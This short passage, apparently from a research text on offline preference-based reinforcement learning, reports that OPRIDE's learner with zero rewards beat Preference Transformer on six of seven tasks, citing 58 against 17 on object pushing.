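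High scores can also come from the data and the base algorithm rather than the labels. Yang and colleagues ran OPRIDE's offline learner on seven tasks with every reward set to zero. It scored higher on six of them than Preference Transformer did with ten comparisons. On the task of pushing an object, for example, it scored 58 and Preference Transformer scored 17.
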